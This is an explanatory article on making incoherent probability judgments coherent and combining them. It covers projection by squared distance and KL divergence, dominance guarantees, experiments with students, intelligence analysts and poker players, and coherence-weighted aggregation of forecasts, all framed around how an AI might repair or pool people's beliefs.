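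The guarantee also depends on measuring accuracy with the score that matches the divergence. For Jones's three events, with stated probabilities of 20%, 70% and 70%, projecting by squared distance gives 0%, 50% and 50%. If the first event happens, the summed Brier score improves from 1.62 to 1.50, but the logarithmic score worsens from 4.02 to infinity. Projecting by binary KL can do the reverse. It changes Hess and Levine's probabilities of 10%, 60% and 99% to about 1%, 11% and 89%. If the second event happens, the logarithmic score improves from 5.22 to 4.43, but the summed Brier score worsens from 1.15 to 1.59.

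In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) studied language models that give different answers to rewordings of the same question. They proved that projection brings such a model closer to an ideal coherent one, as measured by a chosen divergence. Their results suggest that improvement can be guaranteed for a whole family of divergences only under very restrictive assumptions.

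The guaranteed gain is often small. In the A/B example it is 0.0133 in total, or 0.0044 per question. The outcome affects the score far more, since the total is 0.4 higher if neither candidate wins than if A wins. Because the guaranteed gain is the square of a distance, halving the incoherence reduces the gain to a quarter.

Even when the total score improves, the repaired answers can be badly wrong. Kato gives an example in which exactly one of three events happens, with true probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. A forecaster always answers 60%, 60% and 10%, and projection by squared distance changes these answers to 50%, 50% and 0%. The expected Brier score improves, but the average gap between the answers and the true probabilities grows from 16.7 to 20 percentage points. The first answer was exactly right before the projection, and the third event is now given no chance of happening despite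 its true probability of 20%.

Repair also hides evidence of error. The forecaster's original answers added up to 130%, which showed that something was wrong, but the new ones are coherent. Kotawala warns that a projected forecast may be "confidently wrong" and recommends reporting the incoherence distance alongside the usual measures of accuracy. An AI that repairs someone's beliefs should probably keep the original answers for the same reason.

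### Why the nearest answers may not be the best ones

The projection is rarely the only coherent set of answers that dominates the original. In the A/B example, the binary KL repair also has a lower summed Brier score than the original in every outcome: 0.497 if A happens, 0.687 if B happens and 0.867 if neither does. It does worse than the squared-distance repair if A happens and better if neither does, so dominance gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

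Sometimes the best coherent credences don't dominate the incoherent ones, meaning that they don't score better in every outcome. Konek discusses Joshua, an imaginary man who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 20%, which is right, but his credence in tails is also 20%, when it should be 80%. The nearest coherent credences are 50% and 50%, which lower his summed Brier score from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands. All the coherent credences that dominate his put heads between about 42% and 58%, so none of them keeps his correct 20% credence in heads.

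Joshua should choose 20% and 80%. These credences don't dominate his original ones, because they would score 1.28 if the coin landed heads. But they would score only 0.08 if it landed tails, so given the known chances, their expected score is 0.32, much better than 0.50. Joyce argues that dominance reveals a defect in Joshua's credences but doesn't show him what to believe instead. For that, he has to look at his evidence again.

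Projection is therefore a fallback for an AI that wants an accurate forecast. It is reasonable if the AI has only the person's answers and doesn't know which are wrong. If the AI knows something about the coin, or knows that the person is usually right about one kind of question, it can do better on average by using that knowledge, but it gives up projection's guarantee.

### When the assumed logic is wrong

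The proof assumes that every possible outcome is a corner of the coherent set. If the race in the A/B example ends in a tie and both candidates are declared winners, the original answers have a summed Brier score of 0.70 and the repaired ones 0.82, so the repair has made the answers less accurate.

According to Kotawala, projection improves the expected Brier score if the true probabilities of the events are in the coherent set. If they aren't, because some outcomes break the assumed rules, projection can increase the error. This is a practical risk for an AI that has to infer the logical relations between questions from their wording. For example, it might assume that one of three named candidates must win when a fourth is also standing.

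An AI that isn't sure a relation holds can leave it out. The coherent set then becomes larger, so the guaranteed gain may shrink, but the guarantee still holds because every real outcome is still one of the set's corners. If the AI allows for ties in the race, the person's original answers are coherent, because a 20% chance of a tie explains why the probability of "A or B" is 20 points below the sum of the probabilities of A and B. The person may have had ties in mind all along, in which case the AI had misunderstood the question and the answers needed no correction.

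Kotawala tested projection on 1,876 groups of forecasts. He made four for each of 469 groups of questions by randomly mixing the answers of his four language models. He then used the recorded outcomes to compare the forecasts' Brier scores before and after projection.

| Relation between the questions | Number of groups | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 536 | −0.0137 |
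| Two events and "A and B" | 536 | −0.0076 |
| Exactly one event happens | 268 | −0.0048 |
| Two events and "A or B" | 536 | +0.0027 |

The scores improved for three of the four relations, and chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though the 1,876 groups contain the same questions four times over. The scores got slightly worse for "or" questions. This could be chance by the usual statistical standards (p = 0.07), but under the dominance theorem, projection can't worsen the score of any group whose outcomes obey the "or" rule, provided every question in the group counts towards the score. The worse average therefore suggests that some of the recorded outcomes broke the rule. Kotawala also attributes it to a small fraction of "or" questions whose recorded outcomes contradict those of their parts.

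The accuracy gains came almost entirely from the most incoherent groups. The least incoherent half showed no measurable gain, and the most incoherent quarter gained about four and a half times as much as the next quarter. An AI would have lost almost no accuracy by leaving the smaller contradictions uncorrected.

Whether better scores lead to better decisions depends on how someone uses the forecasts. Kotawala simulated bettors who divided their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the stated probabilities. Projection raised their typical payoff by about 18%. With two other betting rules, which correct incoherent probabilities themselves, the gain was about 0.6% and could have been due to chance.

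### Moving part of the way

People can rarely make all their credences coherent, but the philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that getting closer is still worthwhile. As Konek presents her argument, someone who moves straight towards the nearest coherent credences is guaranteed to become more accurate and less exposed to Dutch books with every step. If Joshua raises both his credences from 20% to 21%, his summed Brier score falls from 0.680 to 0.668 whether the coin lands heads or tails. It falls to 0.657 at 22% and keeps falling until he reaches 50%.

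The early steps bring the largest gains. Going halfway in the A/B example gives 46.7% for A, 36.7% for B and 73.3% for "A or B". This halves the incoherence distance, which reduces its square to a quarter and achieves three-quarters of the total gain. If A happens, the summed score falls from 0.500 to 0.490 at the halfway point and to 0.487 after the full repair.

The sure loss also shrinks steadily. De Bona and Staffel (2021) explain in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that, if no bet has a stake of more than £1, the largest sure loss in pence equals the smallest total number of percentage points by which the answers must move to become coherent. The person in the A/B example could be made to lose 20p for certain before the repair and 10p halfway through it.

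A computer can usually calculate the full projection as easily as a partial one, so it has no reason to stop partway if accuracy is all that matters and the logical relations are right. But if the AI should also stay close to what the person said, it could move each answer only half as far and still get most of the guaranteed gain in accuracy.

Konek accepts Staffel's general strategy but objects to using Dutch books to measure how useful credences are. Suppose a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, and Joshua can choose between two options. The safer one pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, which is worth 3.8 on average. The riskier one loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails, which is worth 4.6 on average. If Joshua consults his 20% credence in heads, he correctly chooses the riskier option. Moving his credences in heads and tails halfway towards 50% each halves his sure loss from a Dutch book,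 but it also raises his credence in heads to 35%, so he switches to the safer option, which is worth less on average.

Konek instead proposes measuring how well credences guide action. The measure is how far the option a person would choose based on their credence falls short of the best one, averaged over all the choices between two options that they might face. Under fairly weak assumptions, this average shortfall is a proper score, so the dominance theorem applies to it. This means that for anyone with incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that would guide their choices better on average, whatever happens.

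The accuracy of beliefs and how well they guide decisions may still correspond to different proper scores, and a step that improves one might not improve the other. Konek shows that a single step can improve both if the two scores are similar enough. The Brier score is similar enough to the logarithmic score and to the spherical score, another proper score. But the logarithmic and spherical scores are too different: if someone gives 90% to a claim and 20% to its opposite, no step is guaranteed to improve both. Konek proves the positive result only for a claim and its opposite, and doesn't fully defend the assumption that the two scores must be similar. So the case for moving part of the way is firm for the Brier score, but less certain for the quality of decisions.

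### Learning from new evidence

Incoherent credences also cause trouble when new evidence arrives. Under the standard rule, called conditionalization, someone who learns E should divide their old credence in "A and E" by their old credence in E to get their new credence in A. Suppose the person in the A/B example learns that one of the two candidates has won. The rule gives A a probability of 50/70, or 71%, and B a probability of 40/70, or 57%, which add up to 129% before rounding.

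De Bona and Staffel propose that people plan to respond to evidence in a way that doesn't increase their sure loss. In their example, Jane and Clara both give 40% to "A and B", 40% to "B without A", 90% to B and 10% to "not B". The first two figures imply 80% for B, not 90%, so each woman already faces a sure loss of 10p. Jane plans to give A 50% if she learns that B is true, while Clara plans to give it 30%. Jane's plan adds nothing to her sure loss, but Clara's raises hers to 23p. Any plan that gives A between 44.4% and 55.6% would also keep the sure loss at 10p.

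This amounts to finding the nearest coherent credences, measured by the total change in percentage points, and then applying the standard rule to them. De Bona and Staffel call it tolerant conditionalization. It can allow a wide range of results because many coherent sets of credences tie for nearest. In the race, it allows any figure for A from 43% to 71%.

Squared distance avoids the ties, but the result depends on the order of the steps. Repairing the answers and then applying the standard rule gives A a probability of 43.3/76.7, or 56.5%. Waiting for the news and then projecting the original answers onto the two remaining outcomes gives A 55%. If exactly one of the options in the list must be true, rescaling avoids this discrepancy, because the result is the same whether an AI divides by the total before or after ruling out some options. For other lists of questions, an AI has to decide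 when to make the repair.

De Bona and Staffel designed their rule for people who have no idea where their incoherence comes from, and they don't intend it as a step-by-step procedure or as one that people must always obey. Someone who discovers the mistake behind their incoherence should correct that mistake, even if the correction takes them further from their original credences than the rule allows.

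## How much more accurate are repaired human judgments?

The dominance theorem guarantees that projection improves a person's average Brier score by at least the average squared change in their answers. This minimum improvement is 0.0025 if repair moves every answer by 5 percentage points, and 0.04 if it moves every answer by 20. So the benefit depends on how incoherent people are, which only experiments can measure. Experiments can also test repair with scores that the theorem doesn't cover.

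### Students judging the weather

Osherson and colleagues suspected that people often know something about the chances of events but can't express it as coherent probabilities. Correcting the incoherence would make human judgment easier to use in expert systems (computer programs built on specialists' knowledge). They asked students to judge the chances of simple and complex weather events, and none of the students gave coherent estimates. They then used a computer search to look for the coherent distributions nearest to the students' estimates. The distributions it found were close to those estimates and reliably more accurate by the quadratic scoring rule (also called the Brier score).

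This result is less surprising than it looks. If "nearest" means nearest in squared distance, the score matches the divergence, so the theorem guarantees that repair improves the score and the experiment can show only by how much. The theorem doesn't guarantee a gain if the search uses another divergence or stops at a distribution that is close but not the nearest. An improvement would then be evidence that repair works. Because the repaired estimates were close to the originals, the guaranteed part of the gain must have been modest.

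### General knowledge questions

*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) tested repair on questions of fact. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) later reanalysed the data. In the study, 58 psychology students judged how likely various statements were to be true, with four statements on each of 60 topics. On the first man to walk on the Moon, for example, the statements were that it was Neil Armstrong (A), that it was Buzz Aldrin (B), that it was not Armstrong ("not A"), and that it was one of the two ("A or B").

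Twenty-eight of the students judged the four statements on each topic one after another. The other thirty judged one statement from every topic before seeing a second statement on any topic. To keep their answers consistent, they would have had to remember earlier ones through dozens of unrelated questions.

The researchers compared several ways of repairing the answers. The complement rule requires A and "not A" to total 100%. The additivity rule, used in the A/B race example, requires "A or B" to equal the sum of A and B. Repairing answers with the additivity rule alone worked best, and leaving out the complement rule improved accuracy.

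Collins and colleagues trace this to students who answered 50% when they had no idea. Answers of 50% for A and 50% for "not A" satisfy the complement rule, so the rule can't be used to tell such a student from one who knows the answer. But answers of 50% for "Armstrong was the first man on the Moon", for "Aldrin was" and for "Armstrong or Aldrin was" break the additivity rule by 50 points. Projection by squared distance changes them to 33.3%, 33.3% and 66.7%, which lowers their summed Brier score from 0.750 to 0.667 whoever was first. The gain comes from applying the fact that Armstrong and Aldrin can't both have been first, which the original answers didn't reflect.

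The complement rule can also penalise people for having an opinion. Suppose another student gives 80% to Armstrong, 30% to "not Armstrong", 10% to Aldrin and 90% to "Armstrong or Aldrin". These answers are much more accurate than 50% for everything. They satisfy the additivity rule exactly but break the complement rule by 10 points. An AI that used the complement rule to decide whom to trust would therefore trust this student less than the one who knew nothing.

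Using both rules at once also counts the student's opinion about A twice, so if all four answers are 50%, projection lowers A only to 40%.

Karvetski and colleagues used squared distance for the repair and the matching measure, the Brier score, for accuracy. The theorem therefore guarantees that repair improves the total score for all the statements it covers. However, they present the related statements as extra questions that help improve the forecast of a single event, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any single answer will improve. In the Moon example, repair makes the uninformed student's answer about Armstrong worse.

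The paper reports an improvement of up to 30% from replacing a simple average of a whole group's forecasts with an average that uses repaired answers and gives more weight to coherent people. The 30% is therefore not the gain from repairing one person's answers. Mandel and colleagues report that repair improved the students' accuracy and that weighting then improved it substantially further.

*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports a later experiment that compared probabilities people gave directly with probabilities calculated from their judgments of how likely events were relative to each other. Repairing the judgments always improved accuracy.

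### Intelligence analysts

Mandel and colleagues asked 50 British intelligence analysts to judge which of four tribes a detainee belonged to. The analysts knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population. They also had twelve clues about the detainee, such as age and language, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Bayes' theorem, which combines the population shares with the clues, gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% if the clues are independent within each tribe. The researchers treated these figures as the correct answer.

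The repair made the four probabilities total 100% while changing them as little as possible, measured by squared distance. This cut the analysts' average error by 35%, from 23 percentage points to 15. Accuracy barely changed when the repair also included the analysts' answers about whether the detainee was friendly or hostile and required those to fit the tribe probabilities.

Here the score didn't match the divergence, because the researchers measured accuracy by average absolute error. The correct answer is coherent, so projection was certain to bring every analyst closer to it in squared distance, but the absolute error could have stayed the same or grown. Mandel and colleagues give the example of an imaginary analyst who answers 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. Projection subtracts 5 points from each answer, giving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The sum of squared errors, in percentage points, falls from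 406 to 306, but the average absolute error stays at 8.5 points.

Repair made the real analysts more accurate because their answers had been far too high, by 13.5 points on average in one group and about 19 in the group that had used the technique for weighing hypotheses. The second group gained more from repair, and afterwards the two groups were about equally accurate.

Much of this gain did not depend on what the analysts knew. The researchers also repaired random answers between 0% and 100% in the same way, which reduced the answers' average error from 33 points to 21. This 36% reduction was about the same proportion as for the analysts. The table compares these results with two simple strategies that ignore the clues.

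| Answers | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts' original answers | 23 |
| Random numbers after projection | 21 |
| Analysts' answers after projection | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| Analysts' answers after rescaling | 13 |
| The tribes' shares of the population | 9.5 |
| Average of all 50 analysts' projected answers | 9 |

An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been more accurate than the average analyst's answers, even after projection. Repeating the population shares would have been more accurate still. The clues largely cancelled each other out, so the correct probabilities were fairly even, and any method that brings the average answer down to 25% does well on this problem. Such a method might do less well if the evidence pointed strongly to one tribe.

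This may also explain why rescaling did slightly better than projection. When the total is above 100%, rescaling gives probabilities closer to even than projection does, which helps when the correct probabilities are fairly even. Mandel and colleagues caution that an experiment with only one correct set of probabilities can't show which method is better.

Repair couldn't correct the analysts' poor sense of which tribes were likelier, because neither rescaling nor subtracting a constant can reverse the order of two answers. The correlation between their ranking of the tribes and the correct ranking averaged 0.29 in the group that used the technique and 0.24 in the other group. The rescaled probabilities were roughly the right size but contained little information about how the tribes differed. When the researchers shuffled each analyst's rescaled answers among the tribes, the average error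 rose only from 13 points to 16.

Mandel and colleagues also report cutting error by 61%, from 23 points to 9, but only after averaging the repaired answers of all 50 analysts. An AI with only one person's answers can't get the further improvement that comes from averaging.

### Are more coherent people more accurate?

Studies of repair compare one person's answers before and after a correction. Many other studies compare different people to see whether the more coherent ones are also more accurate. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists several from 1987 onwards that found only a weak connection. Zhu and colleagues describe one in which 125 professional economists judged risks connected with prostate cancer, and the correlation between coherence and accuracy was close to zero (−0.06). Another study found that more expert doctors gave more accurate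 estimates but not more coherent ones.

Some of these studies were unlikely to find a link between coherence and accuracy even if one existed. Zhu and colleagues simulated the economists' study with a model in which people judge probabilities from a limited sample of remembered or imagined cases. The two were related in the model, but the study would have had a 21% chance of detecting the relationship.

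Collins and colleagues criticise another set of early experiments for having too few participants and for measuring coherence poorly. The coherence measure averaged positive and negative errors together, so they could cancel out. Someone whose probabilities totalled 120% on one question and 80% on the next would have looked perfectly coherent. The accuracy measure squared the errors, which prevented them from cancelling, and this mismatch could have hidden a real relationship between coherence and accuracy.

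The opposite mistake is to measure coherence and accuracy on the same answers. Perfectly accurate answers are always coherent, so random errors alone can produce a correlation between the two. One early study asked 35 students to forecast the 1989 World Snooker Championship and used three measures of coherence, whose correlations with accuracy were 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the students' forecasts with random numbers, the 0.22 correlation only fell to 0.19, and one of the 0.39 correlations fell to 0.24. Most of the former and much of the latter may therefore come from the method of measurement. The remaining measure had no correlation with accuracy when the forecasts were random, so its 0.39 is better evidence that coherent people are more accurate.

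The poker experiment avoided this problem by measuring coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another. Zhu and colleagues tested 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players, and 186 experts from an online forum for professionals. Participants estimated how many of 1,000 three-card deals from a full deck would fit various descriptions. The descriptions came in sets of three, and every deal had to fit exactly one description in each set, so the three estimates should have totalled 1,000. In one set, for example, all three cards shared a suit, exactly two did, or none did. Three sets were about cards, and three mathematically equivalent sets were about coloured balls in an urn.

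The researchers measured a person's incoherence on each set by how far the total was from 1,000, and their inaccuracy by how far the three estimates were from the true frequencies. They then correlated incoherence on each set with inaccuracy on each of the other five, giving 30 correlations for each group of players. A high correlation now had to come from something about the person that carried over between sets of questions.

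| Group | Number of people | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 45 | 25 |
| Amateurs | 37 | 16 |
| Experts | 186 | 27 |

No correlation was significantly negative. The 30 correlations in each group all come from the same people, so they aren't independent, but their average was also significantly positive in all three groups. The amateurs' lower count isn't good evidence of a weaker link, because their group was the smallest and its average correlation didn't differ significantly from the others'.

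The link with accuracy looks modest for two other measures of incoherence. One counted how often people gave a narrower description a higher frequency than a broader one that included it. The other compared the answers they gave to matching questions about cards and balls. The average correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.06 to 0.37, and only the experts' correlations were reliably above zero. Even a correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in accuracy between people.

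Poker experience doesn't seem to explain the link. It appeared among people who had never played, and it hardly changed after adjusting for how often people had recently played. Zhu and colleagues suspect that people who have more mental capacity or try harder consider more possibilities before answering, which makes them both more coherent and more accurate. They point to superforecasters, the most accurate participants in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, who are also more coherent than other forecasters on standard reasoning problems.

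Another explanation is knowledge of the particular topic. A student who knows that Armstrong was first on the Moon will give 100% to Armstrong, 0% to Aldrin and 100% to "Armstrong or Aldrin", even with dozens of questions in between. A student who doesn't know can add up the probabilities when the questions come together, but will struggle when they are far apart. Coherence should therefore be a better sign of knowledge when the questions are spaced out, and Collins and colleagues found that it was.

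They also tested whether a student's coherence on the other 59 topics predicted accuracy on the remaining one. It predicted accuracy slightly when the related questions were spaced apart and hardly at all when they were asked together. Coherence on factual questions therefore seems to depend more on knowing the topic than on being a generally careful thinker.

Coherence was a more useful guide in another experiment that Collins and colleagues reanalysed. Its 2,858 participants could work out the right answers by applying Bayes' theorem to figures they were given. Someone who can do this for one question can usually do it for the next, so coherence on one kind of question helped to predict accuracy on another. The poker questions are probably more like these problems than like general knowledge questions, because people can reason about a deck of cards without having memorised the answers.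 Even in that experiment, though, four people who answered 50% to every question were perfectly coherent but off by about 25 points on average.

### Why the link doesn't show that repair works

The student who knows about Armstrong gives coherent answers and has a summed Brier score of zero. The student who answers 50% for Armstrong, for Aldrin and for "Armstrong or Aldrin" is incoherent and scores 0.750. Repairing the second student's answers lowers that score to 0.667, which closes only a ninth of the gap. The first student's answers are coherent because of what they know about the Moon landing, and repair can't give the second student that knowledge.

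The same applies if the link comes from effort or mental capacity. A careful person may consider more evidence, and so give answers that are both more accurate and more coherent. If an AI only corrects a careless person's arithmetic, the answers still leave out the evidence that person missed.

A zero or even negative correlation between people's coherence and their accuracy wouldn't show that repair fails, either. Even if the most coherent people in a group were confidently wrong about everything, projection by squared distance would improve the total Brier score of every incoherent person, because the theorem applies to each person separately. To measure how much repair helps someone, researchers have to score that person's answers before and after repair against the same outcomes.

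## How should an AI combine incoherent judgments from many people?

When an AI combines judgments from several people, it has to resolve disagreements between them as well as contradictions within each person's answers. It can make each person's answers coherent and then average them, average the answers first and then make the result coherent, or do both in one step. It also has to decide how much weight to give each person.

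### Repairing first or averaging first

In Pettigrew's example, Amira gives 50% to an influenza pandemic and 10% to no pandemic, while a second expert, Benito, gives 20% and 60%. Suppose an AI gives Amira's opinion a weight of 0.4 and Benito's 0.6. Repair by squared distance changes Amira's answers to 70% and 30%, and Benito's to 30% and 70%. The weighted average for a pandemic is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%. Averaging the original answers first gives 32% and 40%, which total 28 points less than 100%. The repair then adds 14 points to each, which again gives 46% for a pandemic.

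With rescaling, the order of repairing and averaging matters. Repairing first puts the probability of a pandemic at 83.3% for Amira and 25% for Benito, for a weighted average of 48.3%. Averaging first gives 32% and 40%, as before, and dividing 32 by their total of 72 puts the probability of a pandemic at 44.4%.

The two results differ because Amira's answers total only 60%, while Benito's total 80%, so hers count for less when the AI averages the original answers. Averaging first has the same effect as multiplying each expert's weight by their total, which cuts Amira's share from 40% to a third. Squared distance gives the same result in either order because it adds half of each expert's shortfall from 100% to each of their answers, and the average of the experts' shortfalls equals the shortfall of their averaged answers.

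A geometric average, which multiplies the answers instead of adding them, gives the same result whether the AI rescales before or after averaging. The figure for a pandemic is 0.5^0.4 × 0.2^0.6 = 0.289, and the figure for no pandemic is 0.1^0.4 × 0.6^0.6 = 0.293. Dividing each figure by their total gives a pandemic a probability of 49.6%. Rescaling each expert's answers first would multiply both figures by the same number, which the final division would cancel.

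| Repair | Average | Repair first | Average first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Ordinary | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Rescaling | Ordinary | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| Squared distance | Geometric | 45.8% | 49.6% |
| Rescaling | Geometric | 49.6% | 49.6% |

Pettigrew proves that when exactly one of the listed options must be true, squared distance is the only Bregman divergence that adds up question by question and always gives the same result with an ordinary average, whether we average the judgments first or make them coherent first. Generalized KL is the only one that does so with a geometric average.

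Every other divergence in the family has a matching average. To find it, the AI applies the function φ′ from the dominance theorem to each answer, takes the weighted average of the results, and applies the inverse of φ′. For generalized KL, φ′ is the logarithm, which leads to the geometric average. For binary KL, φ′ is the log-odds, so the AI should average log-odds, which gives Amira and Benito 47.5% in either order. These pairings work only in the direction of divergence for which the dominance theorem holds. If the AI reverses the direction, no divergence in the family works with geometric averaging.

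Even if an AI repairs judgments by minimizing squared distance, the result can depend on whether it averages or repairs first when the rules of probability impose an inequality. The forecaster who gave a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5% was incoherent, because the first probability can't be lower than the second. Suppose a second forecaster gives 60% and 40%, which is coherent. Averaging the two forecasts gives 50% and 45%, which needs no repair because the second forecaster's answers more than offset the first's mistake. But repairing the first forecaster's answers to 45% and 45% before averaging gives 52.5% and 42.5%.

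Pettigrew argues that we should want the order of averaging and repairing not to matter. If the two orders lead to different decisions and we have no principled reason to prefer one, we can't justify acting on either result. He considers whether an AI should average first, because people may be incoherent from judging each claim separately, and averaging first keeps the claims separate for as long as possible. He finds this reason weak, since judging the claims separately caused the mistake. An AI that also reports each expert's repaired beliefs has a better reason to repair first, because readers can then check that the group's figure is the average of the individual ones.

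### Ordinary or geometric averages

Pettigrew prefers squared distance with ordinary averaging, partly because it gives a single answer when the questions overlap. In his example, two coherent experts predict when the next pandemic will happen. Carmen gives 20% to 2019, 30% to 2020 and 50% to neither, and Donal gives 60%, 30% and 10%. For the overlapping question, "2019 or 2020", Carmen gives 50% and Donal gives 90%. With equal weights, ordinary averaging gives "2019 or 2020" 70% whether the AI averages those two answers or adds the averages for the separate years. Taking geometric averages of the three separate options and adding the two years gives 74.3%, but minimising generalized KL over all four questions at once gives 72.8%.

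Unlike ordinary averaging, geometric averaging gives the same result whether the AI combines the experts' opinions before or after they learn new evidence. Suppose both experts learn that the pandemic will start in 2019 or 2020. Carmen's probability for 2019 rises to 40% and Donal's to 66.7%, and the ordinary average of these is 53.3%. If the AI had averaged their opinions before the news, it would have had 40% for 2019 and 70% for "2019 or 2020", and updating on the news would have raised its probability for 2019 to 57.1%. The geometric average is 53.6% either way. Its drawback is that if one expert gives an option 0%, the group's probability for that option is also 0%, however many others disagree.

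In all these examples, the choice of method changes the result by about five points at most, while the experts are 30 or 40 points apart on the main question. Deciding how much weight to give each expert will usually matter more than choosing the method.

### One step, with questions left blank

Osherson and Vardi's coherent approximation principle repairs and averages in one step, by choosing the coherent answers with the smallest total squared distance from everyone's answers. If everybody answers every question, the result is the same as averaging first and then repairing. The principle is more useful when people leave questions blank.

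Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (2006), show that simple averaging can fail in that case. Alice gives event X 75% and event Y 20%. Bob gives X 60% and "X and Y" 40%. Chris gives both Y and "X and Y" 0%. Each person's answers are coherent, but the averages are 67.5% for X, 10% for Y and 20% for "X and Y". These are incoherent because "X and Y" can't be likelier than Y. The one-step method moves Y and "X and Y" to 15% each and leaves X alone. In general, it adjusts the average answers to each question, giving more weight to averages based on more people's answers.

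This gives more weight to people who answer more questions. In the blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), Pettigrew imagines one expert who gives three options 30%, 60% and 10%, and another who gives the first two 20% and 60% and skips the third. If exactly one option is true, the second expert has in effect given the third option 20%. If we fill in that 20%, the group view is 25%, 60% and 15%. If we leave it blank, the group view is 26.25%, 61.25% and 12.5%, which is closer to the first expert's view. Dividing each expert's total distance by the number of questions they answered reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

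Pettigrew solves this by considering every coherent way of filling in the blanks. He measures a candidate's distance from the nearest and farthest of these completions and takes the average. This restores 25%, 60% and 15%. But someone who gives the first option 50% and says nothing about the others has many possible completions, and the method treats them as if they had given the others 25% each. That may be a sensible guess for a forecast, but it is harder to defend as a description of someone who skipped those questions because they had no opinion. The method also needs each person's answers to be coherent already, since incoherent answers have no coherent completion.

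### Tests on five panels

Predd and colleagues tested the one-step method on forecasts from five panels in which people judged different, overlapping events. The panels were 47 business students forecasting share prices, 31 students forecasting the economy, two groups of basketball fans (29 and 36 people) each forecasting one game, and 17 Houston homeowners judging local property and pollution. Everyone judged 10 simple events and 24 combinations such as "X and Y" or "X or not Y", chosen at random. To save computation, the researchers repaired the judgments for one small group of linked events at a time, which took about ten seconds for the largest panel, whereas an earlier search method had taken hours.

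The table shows the Brier score of the average panel member. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced each person's answers with the group's answers to the same questions.

| Panel | Original answers | Each person repaired | Plain average | One-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, game 1 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
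| Basketball, game 2 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Homeowners | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The one-step method lowered the scores by 16% to 31%. The dominance theorem guarantees some improvement, so the experiment mainly shows how large it is. In four of the five panels, plain averaging achieved at least 70% of that gain without any repair. The exception was the panel on shares, probably because its events were built from 30 basic events instead of 10, so fewer people had judged the same combination and there was less to average. The share forecasts also initially scored worse than answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25, and only the one-step method brought their score below that.

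Predd and colleagues also measured how well people told likely events from unlikely ones, which the theorem doesn't cover. They used the gap between the average probability given to events that happened and the average given to events that didn't. Repairing each person's answers separately widened this gap in all five panels, from 6 to 11 points for shares and from 13 to 21 points for the homeowners. Plain averaging left the gap unchanged, so it improved the Brier score only by evening out individual errors. The one-step method widened the gap in four of the five panels, but produced a smaller gap than individual repair in four of the five. Repair therefore seems to recover some knowledge that the original answers obscured, and pooling everyone's answers can obscure it again.

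The later article by Predd and others, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), reports that their method was fast and its accuracy gains were competitive with those of rival methods.

### Giving coherent people more say

The one-step method gives as much weight to a person who contradicts themselves badly as to one who is perfectly coherent. Coherence weighting gives more weight to people whose incoherence distance is smaller. It requires at least two logically related answers from each person, but no record of their past forecasts.

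In the largest test, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues combined nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, made by about 16,000 people. They added weights to the fast one-step method, using two measures of each person's likely credibility. The weighted versions were significantly more accurate than the unweighted ones and took about as long to run.

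Collins and colleagues compare three formulas for turning a person's incoherence distance d into a weight w. The number β controls how much more weight coherent people get, and if it is zero, everyone gets equal weight.

- Exponential: w = e^(−βd)
- Linear: w = ((D − d)/D)^β, where D is the largest incoherence distance in the group
- Rank: w = (1/r)^β, where r is 1 for the most coherent person, 2 for the next, and so on

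The group's answer to a question is the weighted average of each person's answer. Wang and colleagues used the exponential formula, *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* used the linear one, and *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* used the rank one.

Suppose a group has three people. The first is coherent. The second is the person in the A/B example, whose incoherence distance is 0.115. The third answers 50% for A, for B and for "A or B", and has a distance of 0.289. The formulas would weight their judgments as follows.

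| Formula | β | Coherent person | Person in the A/B example | Person who answers 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Exponential | 10 | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| Linear | 1 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Linear | 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Rank | 1 | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Rank | 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

Under the exponential formula, a person's weight depends only on their own incoherence. The linear formula always gives no weight to the least coherent person, even if they are only slightly worse than everyone else. When β is 1, the rank formula gives the second most coherent person half the weight of the most coherent, however close the two are. When β is 10, both the linear and rank formulas come close to letting one person decide for the group.

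### How much weighting helps

The study that used the rank formula found that coherence weighting can improve accuracy, by an amount that depends on the formula and on how people express their probabilities. The benefit was larger on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones, so an AI that measures people's coherence once and reuses the result on unrelated questions may benefit less.

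Collins and colleagues explored these differences by reanalysing six experiments. Two were the general knowledge experiments with 58 students. In the other four, 2,858 people were given a puzzle about an island with two species of turtle that look the same but carry certain genes at different rates. They could work out the answers with Bayes' theorem.

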